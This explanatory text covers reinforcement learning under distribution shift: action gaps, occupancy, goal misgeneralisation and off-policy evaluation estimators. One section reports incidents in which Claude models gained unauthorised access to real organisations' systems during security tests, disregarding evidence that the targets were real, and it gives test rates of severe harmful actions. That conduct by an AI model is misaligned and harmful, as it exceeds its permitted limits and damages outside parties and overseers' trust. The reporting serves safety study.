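The robot's shift is the simplest kind, because it affects only where trips begin. Others can alter the action gaps as well. An action value depends on the dynamics, the rewards and the agent's later actions, but not on where episodes start. Occupancy depends on the starting states, the dynamics and the agent's actions, but not on the rewards. For a fixed set of learned parameters, the five sources in the taxonomy of Wibowo and colleagues can therefore have these effects:

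| Source of shift | Occupancy | True action gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial states | Changes | Stays the same |
| Observation mechanism | Changes | Changes |
| Policy implementation | Changes | Changes |
| Transition dynamics | Changes | Changes |
| Reward mechanism | Stays the same | Changes |

A shift in the initial states can raise a state's occupancy from zero. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins et al., 2021) describes an agent that always starts in the top-left room of a grid during training. A well-trained agent may take almost the same route to the goal every time and never enter the top-right room, where it will start at test time. The action gaps in that room are the same before and after the shift, but they can't be learned from training runs that never enter it.

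Whether the gaps stay the same depends on how finely the modeller describes the states. Suppose the robot's designers record the ramp as a single state, with an action gap of 1 when the ramp is dry and 100 when it is icy. If one visit in a hundred is icy, the average gap is about 2. If half the visits are icy, it is 50.5. The ramp's gap seems to have grown, although the gaps for dry and icy conditions are unchanged.

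An observation shift has its effect by changing the agent's actions. If the agent acts only on its current observation, its probability of taking action a in state s is Σₒ p(o|s) π(a|o). A change in p(o|s) therefore changes the agent's policy over states, even though its parameters stay the same. The performance-difference lemma applies exactly to this case, with π as the policy over states before the shift and π′ as the policy over states after it.

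The result can mislead an overseer. Suppose that on the icy ramp the robot can either crawl, which has a value of 100, or move at normal speed, which has a value of −100. A robot that always crawls has an action gap of 100. If slush then covers its camera and it chooses between the two at random, its action gap falls to zero. The ramp drops off any list based on the action gap just when the robot can no longer handle it. The best-minus-worst score would keep the ramp on the list, because the best action is still far better than the worst.

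Changing how a policy is implemented has the same mathematical effect, though often a milder one, because rounding a value-based agent's numbers mostly reverses choices between actions the agent rated almost equally. If those ratings are accurate, choosing the other action lowers the expected return only slightly in any one state.

With new dynamics or rewards, the environment itself differs, so the performance-difference lemma no longer applies. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) states a companion result, the value difference lemma, for one policy in two environments. That version is for episodes of fixed length. For discounted returns and unchanged starting states, it becomes

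J_new(π) − J_old(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ,ₐ d_new(s,a) [Δr(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ Δp(s′|s,a) V_old(s′)]

where Δr and Δp are the changes in expected reward and in transition probabilities, and V_old is the policy's state value in the old environment. The last term shows when new dynamics matter. They change the policy's value only if they send the agent, on average, to better or worse states than before.

A shift in one state can also change the action gaps in states that lead to it. If the crossing leads to the ramp, a slipperier ramp changes the action values at the crossing, even though the crossing's own surface is the same. Harsher dynamics can raise or lower a gap. On moderately slippery ground, a careless turn that the robot used to recover from may now end in a fall, which makes the choice more important. If the ground is so slippery that no action has any effect, the gap is zero.

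A reward shift can change which states have the largest gaps. If the penalty for a collision falls and the penalty for each move rises, choices beside an obstacle matter less relative to choices between a short route and a long one. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every gap by ten, so each state's share of the expected stakes stays the same.

How much earlier work an overseer can reuse depends on the source of the shift. If only the initial states shift, the old action gaps remain valid and the overseer just has to correct the occupancies, which density ratios are meant to do. The overseer also has to measure the gaps again if the shift comes from any of the other four sources.

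### Familiar tasks with new consequences

Real incidents show how hard it can be to name the source. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic's fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), adds a fourth incident. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

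Such situations were extremely rare. The four incidents involved seven test runs. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other work and found no other cases as severe. The consequences differed from those of an ordinary test because an attack that harms nobody in a sealed exercise can harm outsiders on the open internet.

This was a shift in initial states if the state includes whether the machines on the network are real, since the runs began in a situation the test designers had meant to rule out. Otherwise, it was a shift in dynamics, because the same command now had a different effect. Either way, the goal of the exercise was still to retrieve the hidden information, so an action gap computed from success at that goal would not have included the harm to outsiders.

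Although the setting looked like a familiar exercise, the models had considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. In September, Anthropic concluded that they tended to disregard or misread this evidence and were willing to take harmful actions to complete the task. It calls these two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. This revised its July account, which described the incidents as nearer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation.

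Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic edited what a model could see at a chosen point in its transcript, then reran it from there. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Missing information therefore explains a good part of Opus 4.7's behaviour, whereas for Mythos 5 the shift seems mainly to have exposed a fault already in its policy.

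Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed a fault this severe, and they had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In a later replica of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the replica was a simulation, Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for real systems.

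### When the agent's own estimates are wrong

The action gaps in the table of sources are the true gaps, which follow from the environment and the policy. An agent's own list of high-stakes states relies on learned action values, which can be wrong even if the environment never changes. *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) shows this with an algorithm that learns to manage stock levels. When the data covered only one corner of the range of possible stock levels, the learned values were accurate there but unreliable in the region without data.

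With data from the whole range, all the values were about 0.1 too high. An error like that is harmless here because it cancels out when one action value is subtracted from another. Errors distort an action gap when they affect some actions more than others, which is most likely where the agent has rarely tried the alternatives.

The delivery robot's ramp is such a place. If the robot has always crawled down it, it has no data on what happens there at normal speed. Its network may estimate a value close to the one it learned in the corridor, where speed hardly matters. Suppose it estimates 99.8 for normal speed, when the true value is −100. The estimated action gap on the ramp is then 0.1, the same as in the corridor. Even with the correct deployment occupancies, expected stakes calculated from the robot's own values would be 83 per cent at the crossing and 4 per cent on the ramp.

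The estimate can also be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is a particular danger for offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. Many algorithms adjust Q(s,a) towards the target

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

The maximum selects the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, even if that action never appears in the records. If Q overestimates such an action, nothing in the data corrects the error, and the target passes it back to earlier states. Suppose the robot values normal speed on the ramp at 300 and crawling at 100. The best-minus-mean gap is then 100, which is correct, but the robot ranks the two actions in the wrong order. An overseer would correctly learn from the score that the ramp matters, but not that the robot is about to choose badly.

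An agent's value estimates can become inaccurate when its environment changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) considers agents that learn partly from imagined trajectories. After a sudden change, the critic, which estimates values, scores those trajectories incorrectly under the new rewards and the new rules for when an episode ends. The errors accumulate over longer trajectories. The paper proposes retraining first on the states with the largest errors, which helps only once the agent has some experience of the change.

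Estimates can even get worse during training while performance holds steady or improves. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tracked how much an agent's action values varied within each state, which they call criticality, over the course of training. In one of their two environments, the agent has to pass between two cliffs. The passage is 0.3 units high and each move covers 0.5 units, so a move up or down ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point for hitting a cliff and gains 10 for reaching the goal.

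Ten agents trained for 2,000 episodes, five on each of two schedules for reducing random exploration. One schedule followed a fixed curve. The other reduced exploration when the average reward reached a new best and increased it otherwise. In the agents on the fixed schedule, the most dangerous passage in the maze first stood out as critical and later faded. In the agents on the adaptive schedule, it continued to stand out. Rewards levelled off at around episode 1,200 in both groups with no significant difference, and each group's agents had gone through the passage about 6,000 times on average. An overseer could not have told from the reward curves that the passage no longer stood out as critical in half of the agents.

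The second environment was a simulated highway with four hand-made traffic scenes. On the fixed schedule, criticality in all four scenes rose during roughly the first 1,000 episodes and then fell, even as performance kept improving. On the adaptive schedule, criticality stayed high in three scenes and fell in the fourth after about episode 1,500.

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues call this "unlearning" and suggest that diverse experience of critical states prevents it. Their own data do not fit that explanation well. In the cliff passage, the agents that forgot had chosen more evenly among the four actions, including fatal ones, while those that remembered had mostly moved left and right. The researchers therefore refer to "targeted" diversity and point out that the agents that remembered had longer episodes. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is that the agents learned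 from a memory of limited size. Once an agent stops making fatal moves, newer records replace its records of those moves, and its estimates of them may become inaccurate.

A drop in criticality also need not mean that the agent has forgotten anything. Action values depend on the policy, so a driver that has become better at recovering from a poor lane change has less at stake in the lane change. This could explain some of the decline on the highway. It can't explain the decline in the maze, where a fall ends the episode regardless of the agent's skill. If anything, a fall there forfeits more reward under a better policy. The researchers add that high variance among action values may reflect uncertainty about them instead of real differences between them. With five agents per schedule, the size of the effect is also uncertain. Still, the maze result is a good reason not to assume that a high-scoring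 agent accurately identifies its own high-stakes states.

### States where two goals part

A policy, like a value estimate, can go wrong because it learned something that training never corrected. The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs past enemies and obstacles and earns 10 points for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then placed it at random. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level but usually ignored the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

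In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" required the same actions, so the agent earned the same reward whichever goal it pursued. When the coin is halfway along the level, the two goals require different actions. A level's layout is part of its starting state, so this is another shift in initial states. It turns an unimportant stretch of the level into one where the agent can win or lose all the reward.

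The action gap is a poor way to identify such states. An agent about to run past the coin may do no better than random, and a random jump might even hit the coin. The gap can therefore be zero or negative even though the true best-minus-worst score would be large. The agent's learned values would not help identify these states either. When Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a visible coin, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

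The critic's values didn't even match the agent's behaviour. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, yet the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got that far. A list of high-stakes states based on those values would not reflect the designers' goal or predict the agent's behaviour.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was placed.

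More recently, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one can predict which goal an agent will pursue when two goals conflict. They trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, first one object and then, for most agents, another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs. They fitted a single score per object, separately for each agent. These scores correctly predicted, for about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting, which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between objects in training.

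Those preferences depended on the whole training history. Goals from the first stage continued to influence agents after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes favoured colour. After being trained to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. A pattern found in one set of agents may therefore not hold for another, and an overseer would have to test the agent in question. Brown and Young's model predicts preferences from the sequence of training goals, but they have tried it only in deliberately simple mazes.

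### Would a good enough policy make the shift harmless?

A policy that takes the best action in every state remains optimal if a shift changes only how often the agent visits each state. It maximises the value of every state at once, so it is optimal wherever episodes begin. However, new dynamics or rewards can make a different policy the best one, and a faulty sensor can prevent the agent from carrying out the policy it has learned.

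The larger difficulty is that training rarely establishes that a policy is best everywhere. What it usually establishes is a good average over the training distribution, in which rare states count for little. Kakade and Langford show how far such an average can mislead:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (δ/(1 − γ)) maxₛ d*(s)/d^π(s)

Here π* is an optimal policy, d* is its occupancy at deployment, and d^π is the agent's occupancy in training. The number δ is how much the best single action would improve on what the agent does, averaged over the agent's training states.

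Suppose the delivery robot behaves perfectly except on the ramp, where its choice is 10 worse than the best one, and that an optimal robot would have the same occupancies. Then δ is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the robot falls short of the optimum by 1 in training. At deployment the robot behaves the same way on the ramp, but the ramp is 200 times as common, so a robot that looked nearly optimal in training now performs very badly, with a shortfall of 200. The bound is exact in this case.

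More training on the same distribution may be slow to fix this, because the average reward hardly changes when the agent improves in a rare state. Training can also make such states rarer. In a two-state example from Kakade and Langford, the agent starts out spending 20 per cent of its time in one of the states. As it learns to stay in the other, that share falls as low as one in ten million, and progress stalls for a very long time. They propose starting some training episodes from a more even spread of states.

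In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show that, for one basic method, the upper bound on the number of training updates needed grows with the square of a ratio. This ratio is the optimal policy's occupancy of a state divided by that state's probability under the starting distribution, taken at the state where it is largest. A ratio of 200 multiplies the bound by 40,000. They also prove that methods which follow only the plain gradient of the expected return cannot avoid depending on this ratio, even when they know the gradient exactly. The natural policy gradient, a more sophisticated method, avoids it in the ideal case where the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action. When a limited model has to generalise between states, the ratio reappears in the bound, where it multiplies the model's approximation error.

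The same weakness can make a policy with the wrong goal look good. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers a mouse that should find cheese in a maze but might learn to run to the corner where the cheese usually is. Suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1 per cent of training levels and returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner is optimal in the other 99 per cent, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Anyone who accepts policies within 0.01 of the best could accept this one and then deploy it in mazes where the cheese is rarely in the corner.

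This argument proves that such a policy can pass, but not that training will produce one. Training often did produce one in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. Agents trained on randomly generated levels pursued the wrong goal until the share of training levels where it diverged from the intended goal reached about 10 per cent in two of the three environments and about 1 per cent in the third.

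One proposed remedy is to train the agent on the levels where its regret is highest, meaning that its return falls furthest short of the best possible. An adversary searches for these levels. A policy whose worst-case regret is within a given tolerance of the smallest achievable is also within that tolerance of optimal for every mixture of levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded when the goals called for different behaviour in 1 per cent of the underlying levels. In a more complex environment with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can produce, so it would not cover a misconfigured network that nobody thought to simulate. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels it covers.

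A better policy reduces the danger, since expected stakes measure exposure to error and an agent that never errs on the ramp loses nothing there. If the delivery robot's error rate fell by a factor of 35, it would lose no more to random errors at deployment than in training. But such a low rate would be hard to confirm. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot errs on fewer than one in 10,000 ramp steps, a tester would need about 30,000 independent ramp steps without an error. At the training occupancy of 0.001, collecting them would take about 30 million steps in total.

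## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates a policy's value without running it, using records of what happened under another policy. This is useful when running the policy would be slow, expensive or dangerous. A hospital can't let an untried program choose treatments for patients with sepsis just to see how many survive, but it has records of what its doctors did and how the patients fared. The policy that produced the records is the behaviour policy, b, and the one under evaluation is the target policy, π.

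*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) lists robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy among the fields where people need to estimate a policy's value from another policy's data. In medicine, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses records of clinicians' decisions to estimate how well treatment policies based on language models would perform.

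The records contain only the results of b's actions, and π would act differently. An evaluator can reweight the records to resemble those π would have produced, fit a model that predicts the results of π's actions, or combine the two methods.

### Importance sampling

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. The safe action earns a reward of 1 and the other action earns 0. The behaviour policy takes the safe action half the time. The target policy would take it 90 per cent of the time, so its true value is 0.9. Importance sampling gives each record a weight,

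ρ = π(a|s)/b(a|s)

which is how many times likelier the recorded action is under the target policy. The safe action has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the other action a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is the average of the weighted rewards. If six of ten recorded decisions were safe, it is

(6 × 1.8 × 1 + 4 × 0.2 × 0)/10 = 1.08

The estimate must be too high, because no policy can earn more than 1 here. The behaviour policy happened to choose the safe action six times instead of the expected five, and the weight of 1.8 magnified the excess. The method is unbiased, because half of all records contain the safe action in the long run, so the estimates average 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, the true value. But over many sets of ten records, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.28.

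An episode with many decisions needs a weight for the whole trajectory. Under π, the probability of a trajectory is

p(s₀) π(a₀|s₀) p(s₁|s₀,a₀) π(a₁|s₁) p(s₂|s₁,a₁) …

Dividing this by the same expression for b cancels the starting probability and all the transition probabilities, provided that the environment has not changed. What remains is the product of the action ratios up to step t:

ρ₀:ₜ = ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₜ

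Trajectory importance sampling multiplies the return of each of the n recorded trajectories, each T steps long, by its full weight:

J_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ ρ₀:ₜ₌T₋₁ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

The evaluator needs both policies' action probabilities but no model of the environment. The estimate is unbiased if those probabilities are correct and b has some chance of taking any action that π might take, but its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The behaviour policy's probabilities may also be unknown. If the behaviour policy is a doctor choosing doses, for example, the evaluator has to estimate the probability of each dose from the records, and errors in those estimates bias the result.

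Part of the variance is avoidable. A reward at step 3 can't depend on the action at step 10, yet trajectory importance sampling multiplies it by the ratio for step 10 anyway. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

J_PDIS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ ρ₀:ₜ rₜ

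Leaving out the later ratios causes no bias, because in any state the ratio averages to 1 under the behaviour policy:

Σₐ b(a|s) × π(a|s)/b(a|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) = 1

If the agent in the example makes two such decisions, one after the other and without discounting, the target policy's value is 1.8. The four possible trajectories are equally likely under the behaviour policy, and they give these estimates:

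| Recorded actions | Return | Trajectory importance sampling | Per-decision importance sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, safe | 2 | 6.48 | 5.04 |
| Safe, other | 1 | 0.36 | 1.80 |
| Other, safe | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Other, other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Both methods are right on average, but the standard deviation falls from 2.7 to 2.0.

Weighted importance sampling reduces the variance further by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

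J_WIS = Σᵢ ρ⁽ⁱ⁾ G⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σᵢ ρ⁽ⁱ⁾

where G⁽ⁱ⁾ is the return of trajectory i and ρ⁽ⁱ⁾ is its full weight. For the six safe decisions in ten, this gives 10.8/(10.8 + 0.8) = 0.93. The result is a weighted average of recorded returns, so it can never exceed the highest of them. In exchange, the method is biased. With a single record the weight cancels out and the estimate is just the recorded return, which on average is the behaviour policy's value of 0.5. With ten records the average estimate is 0.88, and the bias disappears as more records arrive. The standard deviation with ten records is 0.08, less than a third of what it was without the division, so the small bias is well worth accepting here. The same division works step by step, and Jiang and Li report that researchers consider this per-decision version the most practical member of the family.

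All these weights measure how much the two policies differ, whether or not the difference matters. In *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023) give the example of a decision that has no effect on the outcome. The plain average of the recorded outcomes is then already a good estimate, and the weights only add noise. For problems with one decision, they propose weighting each record by how much more likely its outcome is under the target policy than under the policy that collected the data. This ratio equals 1 whenever the choice is irrelevant. They prove that if all the weights are exact, the variance is never higher than with ordinary importance sampling.

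### The direct method

The direct method predicts what the target policy would achieve. One version learns the environment's rewards and transitions from the records and then simulates the policy in the learned model. Another, fitted Q evaluation, learns the policy's action values without modelling the transitions:

1. Set the estimate Q̂₀ to zero for every state and action.
2. For each recorded step, compute a target value, y = r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q̂ₖ₋₁(s′,a′).
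3. Fit a new function Q̂ₖ that predicts y from s and a with the smallest mean squared error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Average the result over the n recorded starting states: J_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|s₀) Q̂(s₀,a).

Step 2 resembles the update that makes offline learning prone to overestimation, but it averages over the target policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. The evaluator requires the target policy's action probabilities but not the behaviour policy's.

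This method involves no long products of weights, so its variance is usually low. In the safe-action example, the fitted model would be a table of average rewards, 1 for the safe action and 0 for the other. The estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is exactly right however the ten decisions were split between the two actions, as long as both appear in the records.

The model's estimate can be biased, and the bias is hard to detect. If the model is too simple to represent the true action values, more data will not correct the bias, and Jiang and Li point out that evaluators generally can't measure the error from the records. An ordinary fit also gives the most weight to states that are common in the records, so a model can fit the records well and still be badly wrong about a rare state, such as the delivery robot's icy ramp. In *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, Farajtabar,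 Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) argue that the states the target policy would visit should count most.

### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Statisticians developed the idea, Dudík and colleagues brought it to single decisions in 2011, and Jiang and Li extended it to sequences. For each trajectory, begin after the last step with D_T = 0 and work backwards:

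Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)]

Here V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q̂(s,a) is the model's prediction of the target policy's value in state s. The bracketed term is the difference between what followed the recorded action and what the model predicted. D₀ estimates the target policy's value from one trajectory, and the final estimate is the average of D₀ over all trajectories. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

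Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the same estimator without the recursion, which makes it easier to see why it has two chances to be right:

J_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ { V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ ρ₀:ₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)] }

If the model is correct, rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) averages to Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) by the definition of an action value, so the bracketed term averages to zero. It still averages to zero when multiplied by wrong weights, and the average of V̂(s₀) is the policy's true value.

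Now suppose the weights are correct but the model is wrong. In each state, ρₜQ̂(sₜ,aₜ) averages to V̂(sₜ) under the behaviour policy b, because the weight ρₜ replaces b's action probabilities with π's. On average, the Q̂ term subtracted at each step therefore cancels the V̂ term added at the step before, and the first Q̂ term cancels V̂(s₀). Only the weighted rewards remain, and their sum is the per-decision importance sampling estimate, which is unbiased.

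The safe-action example covers all four combinations. Let the wrong model predict 0.5 for both actions. Let the wrong weights come from an evaluator who believes that the behaviour policy takes the safe action 75 per cent of the time, which makes them 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. In the long run, the doubly robust estimate averages:

| | Correct weights (1.8 and 0.2) | Wrong weights (1.2 and 0.4) |
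| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct model (1 and 0) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong model (0.5 and 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7 |

By themselves, the wrong model would give 0.5 and the wrong weights 0.6. Farajtabar and colleagues show that the bias depends on the product of the two errors. For a single decision, it is the average over the target policy's actions of

[1 − b(a|s)/b̂(a|s)] × [Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a)]

where b̂ is the evaluator's estimate of the behaviour policy. In the bottom right-hand cell, this is 0.9 × (1/3) × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.2. If both errors are small, their product is smaller still, but nothing protects an evaluator who gets both badly wrong.

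"Right" here means unbiased, and a single estimate can still be far off. With the correct weights, the wrong model and six safe decisions in ten, the doubly robust estimate is 1.0, which is better than 1.08 but still too high. A good model makes the surprises smaller, which leaves less for the weights to magnify, but it can't remove surprises that come from chance in the environment. Jiang and Li prove that some of this variance is unavoidable. If the evaluator assumes nothing about the environment's structure except that the sets of possible actions and observations are finite, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than the doubly robust one with perfect action values. They also warn that the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the model and the corrections use the same data. One solution is to split the records in half, fit a model on each half, use each model to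 evaluate the other half, and average the two results.

Thomas and Brunskill built two small environments to show when the combination helps. In ModelFail, the model could never represent the environment correctly, so the direct method's error stopped falling as the data grew, while the error of a weighted doubly robust estimator kept shrinking. In ModelWin, the model quickly became accurate, and the direct method did better because the importance weights amplified noise in the doubly robust estimator. Their own method, MAGIC, mixes estimates that use importance weights for the first few steps of a trajectory and the model for the rest. It chooses the mixture with the lowest estimated squared error, and in these tests it came close to or beat the better of the other two methods.

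### Which estimator works best

In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments, including small graphs, grids, the Mountain Car control problem and the Atari racing game Enduro. They varied the length of the episodes, the amount of data, the randomness of the environment and the difference between the two policies. They repeated each experiment ten times and calculated the true value by running the target policy 10,000 times. No method or class of methods was consistently best. Their recommendations depend on the conditions:

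| Conditions | Recommended estimator | How often it came within 10 per cent of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random environment, very different policies | Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% |
| Moderately different policies, plenty of computing power | Q(λ), which extends fitted Q evaluation over several steps | 15.0% |
| Long episodes, similar policies | A density-ratio method, which weights states instead of action sequences | 19.0% |
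| Short episodes, similar policies | Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |
| A model that badly misrepresents the environment | MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |

Even the most successful estimator in the table was therefore well short of the best in 70 per cent of conditions. Doubly robust methods often did worse than direct ones when the environment was random, data were scarce or the evaluator had to estimate the behaviour policy, which contradicts the common belief that they always do better. Episode length also mattered less than expected. In one comparison, longer episodes made estimates about ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. In Enduro, where episodes lasted 1,000 steps, none of the direct methods convincingly beat the plain average of the recorded returns.

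Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) then gave researchers a common set of harder tests, known as DOPE, in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the target policies are snapshots from different stages of training, and the benchmark measures how well an estimator selects policies as well as how well it predicts their values. One measure, regret, is how much value an evaluator loses by choosing the policy that the estimates rank highest. *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the tasks are difficult because the target policies are less likely to visit the same states as the policies that produced the data.

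*STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) compared six existing methods on five control tasks, three of them with simulated robots from the DOPE tests, and still found no single best method. Simulation in a learned model had the lowest error on two tasks, the doubly robust estimator on two others, and a diffusion model, which generates whole trajectories at once, on the fifth. On that fifth task, which involves a running robot called HalfCheetah, the doubly robust estimator had the largest error. Its rankings of the policies had a correlation of −0.48 with the true ones, so the reverse rankings would have been more accurate. The paper's own method generates short stretches of trajectory with a diffusion model and joins them together. It had the lowest error on four of the five tasks, although a comparison by a method's inventors may favour it.

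These results are uneven partly because the records may lack the states the target policy would visit. Rawat tried to rank a set of discount policies using records from one policy that randomised its actions, as companies do in an A/B test. Randomising showed what each action does in the states that policy reached, but the best policy would have spent 75 per cent of its time in states beyond nearly all of those. The ranking from fitted Q evaluation had a correlation of −0.04 with the true one. In per-decision importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator, a few trajectories had nearly all the weight, which left an effective sample size of about 1.5 out of 500. Records from several past policies improved both the fitted Q estimates and the weighted ones.

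A failure that is harder to detect occurs when the records leave out part of the state. In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) simulated debt collection with a million loans per run and evaluated a policy's first action. In their simulator, borrowers with hidden payment difficulties were less likely to repay, and the old policy was more likely to send someone to visit them. The records therefore made visits look less effective than they were. Five standard estimators, including the direct method, weighted importance sampling and a doubly robust one, gave nearly identical estimates, all about a fifth below the visiting policy's true score. The doubly robust estimator's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value in 4 of 40 runs, compared with 35 of 40 when the hidden factors did not influence the old policy.

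The five estimators agreed because their formulas are almost equivalent when they all use the same table of average outcomes and action frequencies. Estimators based on a more flexible machine-learning model disagreed more, but their estimates were also too low by a similar amount. Prado and colleagues found no such error when they used only decisions that the old policy had made at random with known probabilities, but the intervals were about three times as wide.

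Researchers often check one estimator against others, but this can miss errors that the estimators share. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, reports four estimates of each treatment policy's value, from a learned model, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimator, to "triangulate" it. The comparison can expose a bad model or unstable weights, because these affect the four estimates differently. It can't be relied on to expose a factor that doctors saw but nobody recorded, because all four estimates use the same incomplete records.

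When the records contain everything relevant, the choice of estimator mostly depends on how much the evaluator trusts the model. In a separate test with one decision and exactly known weights, Prado and colleagues gave the estimators 2,000 records and repeated this 200 times. With a suitable model, the direct method had a typical error of 0.097, slightly below the doubly robust estimator's 0.106 and well below importance sampling's 0.129. With a model that ignored the circumstances of each decision, the direct method underestimated the policy's value by 44 per cent, and its typical error rose to 0.153. The doubly robust estimator's error hardly changed, at 0.110. The doubly robust estimator is the safer default when the evaluator has reliable weights but doubts the model, while the direct method is often better when the weights are poor or the policies differ greatly.

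### Stakes behind an average

OPE usually produces a single number, the target policy's estimated average return. An overseer can use it to decide whether to deploy the policy, preferably with a margin for error. Jiang and Li tested a rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each candidate's estimate and keeps the current policy unless a candidate still looks better. In Mountain Car, this rule accepted good new policies more readily with doubly robust estimates than with importance sampling. When they supplied bad candidates, smaller margins made the rule less safe with either estimator.

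Even a perfect estimate of the average would not show which states are high-stakes. Suppose the delivery robot's current policy sends it over the road crossing, and a new policy would send it down the icy ramp. Both policies have a value of 90. For simplicity, assume the action gaps are the same as before under both policies: 0.1 in the corridor, 2 at the crossing and 100 on the ramp.

| State | Occupancy, current policy | Expected stakes | Occupancy, new policy | Expected stakes |
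| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 0.799 | 0.08 | 0.799 | 0.08 |
| Crossing | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Icy ramp | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 20 |
| Total | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 20.08 |

The new policy is about 35 times as exposed to occasional random errors as the other, and nearly all of that exposure is on the ramp. An overseer who saw only the two values would consider the policies equally good.

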